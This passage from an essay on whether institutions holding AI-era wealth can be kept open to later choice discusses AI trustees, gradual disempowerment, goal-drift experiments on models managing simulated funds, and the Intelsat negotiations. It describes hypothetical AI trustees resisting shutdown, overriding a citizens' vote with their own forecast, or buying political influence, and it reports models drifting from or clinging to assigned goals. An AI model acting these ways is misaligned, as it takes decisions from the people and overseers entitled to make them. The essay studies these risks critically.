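Finnveden and colleagues say much more about what is feasible than about what is likely. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem of aligning AI with its designers' intentions, which nobody has solved yet. They expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than ordinary politics to continue, if people keep building more capable AI without solving this problem. They also accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could not later change.

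Wei Dai raised another problem in reply to the paper. Suppose a civilisation has committed itself forever to maximising pleasure. An AI finds an argument for a more efficient way to produce pleasure and accepts it because of a flaw in its own reasoning, so the civilisation ends up producing something else. Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested repeating such reasoning under different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it.

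An institution could avoid value drift by forbidding any reasoning that might change its values, but the paper notes that this would halt progress in philosophy. A body that holds wealth while people reflect collectively on their values can't forbid such reasoning, so it has to accept some risk of drift.

### What loosened old endowments

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill restates the argument that a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put the police and army under the constitution's rules. It could store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check whether later versions still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this check to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant. A single country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could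 have AI systems enforce a treaty between them.

The Forethought essay also explains why earlier arrangements rarely lasted. Rulers died, the next generation had different values, and subjects rebelled. Leaders made mistakes or faced unexpected disasters and inventions, and rival countries competed with them or conquered them. MacAskill thinks that advanced AI could weaken all of these sources of change, and that a group secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for longer.

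Similar forces loosened the old endowments, and an AI trustee would remove only some of them.

| What loosened the founder's control | Example | With an AI trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees died or failed | Barings collapsed, and Farrer's fund passed to other trustees | Stored copies could keep the original trustee in place |
| Managers reinterpreted the deed | Rich families drew income from a Jerusalem soup kitchen for the poor | The original AI could reject the new reading |
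| Relatives influenced the trustees | Thellusson's trustees reportedly bought estates for the family's convenience | The AI would have no friends or career to protect, but people could still mislead it |
| Courts changed the purpose | English judges released Farrer's fund to reduce the national debt | No change, as long as the AI has to obey courts |
| Governments took the property | States took over waqfs in the nineteenth century | No change, unless the AI controls police or soldiers |

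An AI trustee would mainly stop insiders from loosening an institution's rules. The poor of Jerusalem would have been better off with a trustee that refused to feed the rich. But a trustee that strictly enforced the one-year limit on leases might have left Istanbul's burnt waqf buildings in ruins.

Courts and governments are not part of the trust, so an AI trustee would not stop them from changing it. If an AI had managed Farrer's fund from 1928, it could have kept reinvesting the income as the deed required, and the Attorney General could still have asked the High Court to intervene in 2018. Under ordinary law, an AI trustee would be like a human one but would follow the deed more strictly. MacAskill's constitution is more dangerous because the AI also controls the people and machines that would enforce a court's order against it.

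### Instructions to keep the choice open

An AI trustee could also protect later people's freedom to choose. One goal that Finnveden and colleagues say an institution could preserve is making sure that future decisions are democratic. The founders of the hypothetical fund of 100 units could tell an AI to hold only assets it can sell, publish its accounts, organise a vote in year 30 and carry out the result. An AI that followed this fixed date could not postpone the decision until opinion suited it, as the board of nine did.

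If founders ask the AI to judge what people really want, they could give it grounds to ignore a vote. For example, a deed might tell the AI to carry out whatever citizens would choose after careful reflection. If 60 per cent vote for hospitals in year 30, but the AI predicts that most would prefer to settle space after ten more years of thought, it could ignore the vote and still be following the deed.

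In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Wei Dai raised a version of this problem, in which an AI that serves what its user would want on reflection might resist the user's actual attempt to switch it off. Christiano replied that an AI with a good enough understanding of people should be right on average when it declined to be corrected. He added that, for robustness, people might want to make AI always accept correction.

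Always accepting correction is the better rule for a holding body. An AI that replaced the vote with its own forecast would have captured the decision, and citizens would never learn whether the forecast was right. But the rule makes checking the AI against its original version less useful. A copy from year 0 might treat thirty years of moral progress as drift and try to undo it, so citizens need the power to amend the original too. Whoever controls the amendments could then capture the AI, much as a majority captured the board of nine.

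### When institutions stop needing people

Even an institution with no plan to entrench itself might stop serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because institutions need them to function. Workers earn about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to educate people and grant them more rights. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders.

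If AI does this work, people could keep their votes but lose much of the practical power behind them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Nobody has to plan the change. Companies and governments that insist on slower human decisions fall behind those that don't, which then use their money and influence to encourage more automation.

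The argument applies directly to public AI funds. A government might tax AI companies and pay every household from the proceeds to make up for lost wages. Households would depend on the government for income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the remedy for people's lost economic power relies more heavily on a state that has less need to please them.

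Norway shows that a large public fund need not have this effect. The oil fund covers only part of the budget, so the government still needs taxpayers, and parliament has kept control of the fund. A country that lived almost entirely on AI income would be a harder test.

People may also lose the ability to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions bypass human judgment because it is slow and expensive. In this account, people get less practice at judging each time this happens, until they can no longer contest what the AI decides. Kuran made a similar point about waqfs, whose users received services but had no experience of running them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking whether people still have practical ways to challenge or replace the systems they rely on. A fund could test this by holding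 regular drills in which citizens' representatives replace its AI manager and run the fund without it for a month.

### Would anybody stay in control?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power if AI were aligned, because people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. Davidson expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a small number of owners, executives and officials. This group would be small enough to coordinate, and its members would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

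Davidson also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be a great improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. And because the process would be gradual, people could study it and respond as it happened.

Kulveit answered in *Also very rough response* that an institution's AI would serve the institution rather than whoever was nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends it. If the US government's AI systems served the state, officials would merely approve the systems' decisions, but if the systems served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship.

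Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which is unlike a gradual, unnoticed change. The example is also weak because the power to spend the king's revenue passed to a parliament that more and more people could elect.

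Davidson's prediction would already be a bad outcome for an institution that holds AI wealth. If a few dozen owners and officials decide the final use, the wealth is under human control, but most people have no part in the decision. Under Taylor's theorem, the share of those owners and officials would count as a success for humanity's coalition.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. Jedlička argues that they include many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow them down, as if people would lose their influence without organising against it. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause large political upheavals. This is a fair objection to treating disempowerment as the default, but opposition needs leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, and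 AI could remove that need, so people would have to organise while their labour still matters.

### Do AI systems keep the goals they are given?

An AI trustee would have to follow its deed for decades, under pressure, and pass its duties on to later versions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested something close to this. They put AI models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit. News, market data and messages from stakeholders then pushed the models towards buying shares in companies with low emissions. Menon and colleagues measured how far each model strayed as

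drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

A model with 70 units in profitable stocks and 30 in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.3, and one that has switched completely has a drift of 1.

An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal, while the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from the goal, several continued in the same direction. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. Some other models identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

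This is a problem for the plan to consult a fresh copy of the original AI, because the obvious way to brief the copy is with its predecessor's records. In these experiments, reading such records often misled a model that kept to its goal when it worked alone. Briefing several copies from independent sources, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, would be a sensible precaution.

In another experiment, which resembled a waiting period, the deed in effect required the manager to reduce emissions for 32 rounds and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund until ten rounds after the switch was due, and a newer model then took over. Most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently completed the switch within ten rounds. An AI trustee that made the same mistake in year 30 would spend its new income on the citizens'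 choice and leave the accumulated wealth where it was.

Menon and colleagues also rewrote the instructions partway through a run, which is like amending a deed. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Claude that reasoned before acting adopted the new one. So the models could fail either by abandoning a goal they should have kept or by keeping one they should have abandoned. The evidence is limited because each stock-trading experiment used only ten runs, a similar test in a simulated emergency room gave different results, and stronger models have since replaced all of these. The results are more useful for deciding which tests an AI trustee should pass than for predicting whether future systems will pass them.

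### Ambiguous deeds

Clearer instructions helped in some cases. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when its instructions stated that it had to use its whole budget, including money already invested. Founders can fix an omission like that once they notice it, but a deed for a thirty-year trust will contain a lot of wording that nobody has tested.

AI companies' rulebooks for model behaviour can also be ambiguous. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet could not determine whether some answers complied with OpenAI's rules, because it was unclear whether adding a disclaimer made a sensitive answer safe enough. Asking the original AI would produce a consistent ruling in such a case, but not necessarily the one the founders intended.

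Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tried to measure how well models obey written rules. They collected 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's rulebooks, laws and financial regulations. Three AI models judged whether an AI could obey or break each rule in a single response or action. At least two judged that it could for 489 of the rules, but all three agreed on only 309. The 489 included 68 per cent of the rules from the companies' rulebooks and about 25 per cent of those from financial conduct regulations, which mostly tell firms how to organise themselves.

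A trust deed is more like the regulations, because nobody can tell from one answer whether a trustee has invested prudently for thirty years or given citizens a fair chance to deliberate. A test that judges answers one at a time would therefore miss many of the most important duties.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, failed 70.7 per cent of the tested hard constraints in OpenAI's rulebook, while two Claude models failed 0 and 9.1 per cent of those in Anthropic's. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Models usually obey such rules, so the true failure rates are probably lower. Changing the AI judge left the models' ranking the same but moved one model's overall score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a deed required a compliance score of 0.8, the same trustee could therefore pass or fail depending on who chose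 the judge.

### Who should be able to overrule it?

An ordinary trust cannot use force, so its AI trustee would need banks to move its money and courts to recognise its ownership, and either could stop it. But a very rich fund could buy influence. If its deed required the AI to protect the principal above all else, the AI might treat paying for lobbyists and friendly candidates as good management. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a small elite keeps its power by buying influence, and an AI trustee could do this more patiently than any family. Founders should therefore explicitly forbid political spending and have someone other than the AI check the accounts.

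They also have to decide whether a legislature can overrule the AI. Like a charter that is hard to amend, an AI that can't be overruled would block changes by a greedy government, but also by a wiser public. One compromise is to have the AI enforce the deed against the fund's managers and recipients, who have the most to gain from bending it, while an elected legislature can change the deed by two public votes with an election between them. The AI could delay a raid on the fund and warn the public, but it could not prevent a change that voters had twice had the chance to stop.

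## Temporary institutions: Intelsat and proposals for short periods of reflection

An AI trustee might keep its founders' rules for centuries. Founders who doubt their own rules could instead set up an institution that its members must renegotiate after a few years. This helps only if whoever holds power in the meantime gives it up. That mostly happened at Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite network. Intelsat provided a telephone and television service rather than storing wealth, so its members postponed deciding who should control it, but not what it was for.

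### The 1964 interim agreement

President Kennedy proposed a worldwide satellite system to the United Nations in 1961. The next year Congress authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to represent the United States in it. Comsat sold half its shares to the public and half to communications companies, according to its anniversary history, *COMSAT at 10*. Shareholders elected twelve directors and the US president appointed three.

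American officials first expected Comsat to sign a separate agreement with each country. But the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation, according to the former Intelsat official Joseph Pelton in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025).

The resulting *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) made Comsat the system's manager and gave it a quota of 61 per cent, which set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 per cent between them, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore not fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83), so it could not lose an ordinary majority vote.

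Important decisions, such as the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points of support on top of the votes of Comsat, the largest member. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so Comsat also needed votes from some European members. If members still disagreed after sixty days, the requirement for some decisions about the early satellites fell to 8.5 points, which Comsat could get from those three countries alone.

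In return, the Europeans got a promise of renegotiation. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the members aimed to have them in force a year later. But another article kept the interim agreement in effect until its replacement was ready, so Comsat lost nothing if the talks ran late.

### Why Comsat gave way

The conference opened in February 1969. A briefing paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, shows that the United States wanted to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and to give an assembly of members only a minor role. In a draft from that month, Comsat (1969) pointed out that the interim agreement did not specify what would happen to members who refused to join its replacement.

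In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the American delegation, recalls that its first chairman, Leonard Marks, hoped to finish the talks in one meeting. They took 27 months. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and governments agreed on the text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, more than three years after the target date, and Comsat managed the satellites throughout.

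The permanent agreement needed the approval of two thirds of the interim members, who together had to hold two thirds of the quotas. Comsat alone held more than half, so the other members could not replace the interim agreement without American consent.

Washburn credits Comsat's managers with recognising that an organisation that grew from 69 to 79 countries during the talks had to become more international. He was sympathetic to Comsat and had once bought its shares for his daughter. His account also suggests a better explanation, that Comsat did not have the final say. The delegation also included the State Department and the communications regulator, and one dispute went as far as the White House.

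The US government's aims were different from the company's. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the government wanted to use satellites to win friends during the Cold War, and an openly American monopoly would have undermined that. The Americans and Europeans both expected America's technical lead to shrink. The Europeans had therefore agreed to wait until they could bargain from a stronger position, while American negotiators had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

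### What Comsat kept

The permanent agreement appears in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager** | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own executive |
| **American votes** | 61 per cent at first, always above half | At most 40 per cent |
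| **Overruling the United States** | Impossible | Possible if all but three board members agree |
| **Separate satellite systems** | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block the usual two-thirds majority. But the board of about twenty members could also act if all but three agreed, however many votes those three had. The United States therefore needed three allies to block a decision.

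The new agreement also set dates for Comsat's departure. The board had to begin a study of permanent management within one year and report within four. An assembly of governments, each with one vote, had to choose a structure within five years. A director general would take over by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until its contract ended in February 1979.

Comsat kept the largest vote and remained manager for six more years. The new executive had to hire outside firms for technical work "to the maximum extent practicable", and Washburn expected this requirement to bring Comsat business for a long time.

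Intelsat had also settled on its design during the interim period. It used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations. Forethought argues that the American government cared most about this early choice, because the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a different network that served mainly rich countries. By Comsat's tenth anniversary, 49 countries had ground stations in the system. An interim manager can thus hand over control after making the choice it cares about most.

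Negotiators argued for weeks over whether to allow separate satellite systems. The United States wanted a single global network, while Europeans wanted the right to launch their own satellites. The two sides agreed that members would consult Intelsat before launching a rival international system, but that its findings would be only recommendations. A letter in the U.S. State Department's records describes a dispute over whether a proposal that fell short of two-thirds support counted as rejected. By 1985 the American regulator was itself approving private competitors to Intelsat.

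### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's 2025 report argues that Intelsat would be a good model if countries built AGI together, though it does not claim that they should. One reason is that Intelsat took only two years to set up. A few countries negotiated the deal and left their hardest disagreements for later. Weighted voting gave the United States control while leaving its allies some influence.

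According to the report, AGI would have more military uses than satellites, so the United States might be less willing to share it. The report adds that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines.

The most important consideration in a temporary arrangement is whose position improves while it lasts. Intelsat's other members expected to gain strength. With AGI, a small lead could grow quickly, and the report acknowledges that an increasingly dominant country may be less willing to trade away later influence. Such a country would also have less reason to keep a promise to renegotiate.

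Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and amendments would need two thirds, so the United States could block any amendment. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner, but the draft sets no consequence for missing that deadline.

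Its physical safeguards are stronger. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founding member's leaders could shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, if technically possible. These measures would give the allies leverage at the deadline, unless the United States could by then build an equally good system alone.

### Ten years that buy twenty

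In the Forethought essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill describes a dangerous way that a short arrangement can turn into a long one, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Even if they never planned to rule forever, they have a reason to keep extending their power, because it helps them promote whatever they value. They may even think it reckless to step down if fascists might take over.

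Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a hopeful version. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month, find that it needs more time, and extend the pause by another month, then by several. Or it might invite every country to a one-month convention, which could write a constitution that lasts only a year. Governments could agree to a month of reflection far more easily than to decades of it. They would also have more information and better AI advice when deciding on each extension, and a short period of reflection might persuade them that they need a longer one.

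Both versions depend on each period making the next one safer. Suppose rulers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in their first term, and the risk halves every term. Their chance of never losing power is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ... ≈ 0.81.

If the risk of losing power stayed at 10 per cent per term, they would have only a 12 per cent chance of staying in power for twenty terms. The same calculation applies to the risk of ending a period of reflection too soon.

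A government that adds a month to a pause may be thinking carefully or entrenching itself, and the first extension can look the same in both cases. One sign is whether people outside the government will find the next extension easier or harder to refuse. Comsat's partners became harder to ignore over time. But if a leading country continues secret AI research during a pause and alone decides when the pause ends, each month weakens the other countries. The pause is safer if they can inspect its laboratories and must agree to every extension.

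By this test, the draft treaty's deadline of up to five years after AGI looks too late. The allies would be better able to insist on permanent terms before AGI, or within months of it.

### Should every law expire?

Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to be temporary. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He therefore concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, rounding up.

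Jefferson anticipated the objection that people could repeal a law they disliked. He replied that repeal would be enough only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions take over legislatures, and bribery and personal interest lead members astray. North and Pierson later gave similar reasons why bad institutions survive.

Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that lapsed on a fixed date would risk leaving nobody in charge for a time. It would also lose the respect that comes with age, and every expiry would encourage factions to fight over what came next. People would be reluctant to invest if their property rights might soon disappear. He added that some debts, such as those incurred in a war of independence, benefit later generations, who can fairly help repay them. He thought people who leave a law in force have tacitly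 accepted it.

Madison's last argument is the weakest, because Jefferson had already explained why people may fail to repeal a law they oppose. A gap between old and new rules is more dangerous for a body that holds wealth, since someone could take the money before its members agreed on the new rules.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended binding rules in a 1988 essay on precommitment and democracy. He compared constitutions to the rules of grammar or chess, which restrict an activity but also make it possible. Citizens who had to renegotiate the voting rules before each vote would have little time for anything else. Holmes also argued that one generation can restrict the next to protect the choices of the one after that. A thirty-year ban on spending a fund's principal, for example, restricts the next generation so that a later one can choose how to use the money.

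Holmes's argument supports rules that protect elections, free speech and the principal itself. It gives much less support to a rule that names the final use, because such a rule settles the question people are meant to discuss. It also does not show that a procedure should last forever. Regular review need not cause the constant upheaval that Madison feared. Some American states already use a mild version of Jefferson's idea, regularly asking voters whether to call a constitutional convention. In 2022 about 70 per cent of Alaskan voters said no, although some supporters of the dividend hoped a convention would protect it.

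### Who would enforce a long reflection?

Robin Hanson objects that the long reflection needs someone powerful enough to stop everyone else from acting. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that a central power able to limit competition between nations could itself lock in humanity's values. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past. He is sceptical that immortal AI would keep stable values on its own, since firms and cities can last indefinitely and still change. He worries that regulators would remove the competition that drives such change.

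MacAskill accepts part of this and calls it the lock-in paradox, because society must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. He replies that unrestricted competition also favors some ideologies over others, by rewarding those that produce the most military power. That is a good reason not to leave everything to competition, but it doesn't show that a regulator would ever give up its power.

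Bootstrapping answers Hanson's objection better for short periods of reflection than for long ones. A country with a clear lead could pause for a month without governing anyone else. But if the pause stretched into years, its rivals would catch up, so it would eventually need their agreement or the power to stop them.

The EA Forum entry on the long reflection records a related criticism, that at every stage reducing the risk of catastrophe conflicts with keeping options open, so humanity can't finish one before starting the other. This counts against a plan that postpones all important choices until the world is safe. Postponing a particular choice, such as how to divide up space or spend a fund's principal, requires much less power than postponing all of them.

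Intelsat is some evidence that a dominant member can give way. But Comsat had no army, and its partners could refuse to build ground stations or could develop their own satellites. Intelsat therefore does not show that a power strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause would do the same.

### Do sunset clauses end programmes?

A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters therefore have to win a vote to keep it, rather than just block its repeal, and opponents can succeed by doing nothing. Intelsat's interim agreement had a target date but no sunset clause, so delay helped the side that already had control.

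Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 36 American states had one by the early 1980s. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and many of the agencies they closed were minor. Texas kept its system and has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 others since 1977, but most agencies survived their reviews, often with changes.

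Sunset clauses on individual laws have had mixed results. Congress let its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire after ten years. It also put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Congress extended a tax credit for business research about 16 times between 1981 and 2015, when it made the credit permanent. British income tax formally expires every year, and Parliament always renews it.

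The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that temporary tax breaks can strengthen interest groups' influence on politics, because each deadline gives politicians another chance to seek donations from the firms that benefit. The research credit fits this account. The weapons ban, by contrast, had well-organised opponents who needed only to stop a new vote.

This evidence doesn't measure the average effect of sunset clauses. Legislators often attach them to controversial laws, which might have ended sooner anyway. A fair test would compare similar programmes, some of which received an expiry date for unrelated reasons. Still, a deadline seems to work best when few people depend on a programme or its opponents are strong. A fund that pays every household is nearly the opposite case, so its recipients would probably win every renewal.

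### Rules for a temporary holding body

Intelsat is only one case, and the evidence on sunset clauses is uneven, but both suggest some precautions for a body like the hypothetical fund of 100 units, which is supposed to hand its wealth to citizens in year 30.

1. Decide in advance what happens if people miss the deadline. Comsat stayed in charge for three extra years because the interim agreement simply continued, but dissolving the fund would create Madison's gap. The charter could instead pass the money to a caretaker with the power to protect it but not to make grants or choose board members.

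2. Give the renewal vote to people who neither run the fund nor depend on it. Comsat gave way partly because a government with other aims could overrule it, while firms that benefited from the research credit kept winning extensions. If every household receives payments, no such group exists, so a temporary fund should avoid universal payments while it waits.

3. Break the handover into dated steps. Intelsat's members missed a single deadline by three years, then gave Comsat's departure a series of deadlines for the study, the report, the new structure and the new chief executive. Citizens who see the board miss the first step have time to go to court before the last one.

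4. Protect outsiders' leverage during the wait. Intelsat's smaller members grew stronger, but the partners of a leading AI country may grow weaker. The draft treaty's shutdown switches are one remedy. For a fund, a court could keep the power to freeze its accounts, and could test that power every year.

5. Treat large early purchases as if they were permanent. Satellite design outlasted Comsat's control, as Franklin's school in Boston outlasted his first managers. The 1964 agreement required wider support for the choice of satellite than for ordinary decisions, and a charter could do the same for assets that are hard to sell.

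6. Let members leave. The right to launch separate satellites was useful to Europeans and later to Americans. A fund could let a region withdraw its share after several years' notice and try another approach, which would also help the trial and error that North valued. But leaving has a cost for those who stay. Competition weakened rich countries' support for Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

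7. Hold few reviews, and hold the first one early. Suppose each review carries a 2 per cent risk that a temporary majority raids the fund. Yearly reviews for thirty years would carry a 45 per cent risk in total, whereas reviews in years 3, 10, 20 and 30 would carry about 8 per cent. The states that abandoned their sunset laws also suggest that legislators tire of frequent reviews. The review in year 3 matters most for the fund's design because, as in the urn, a change of course is easiest before much has built up behind the first choice.
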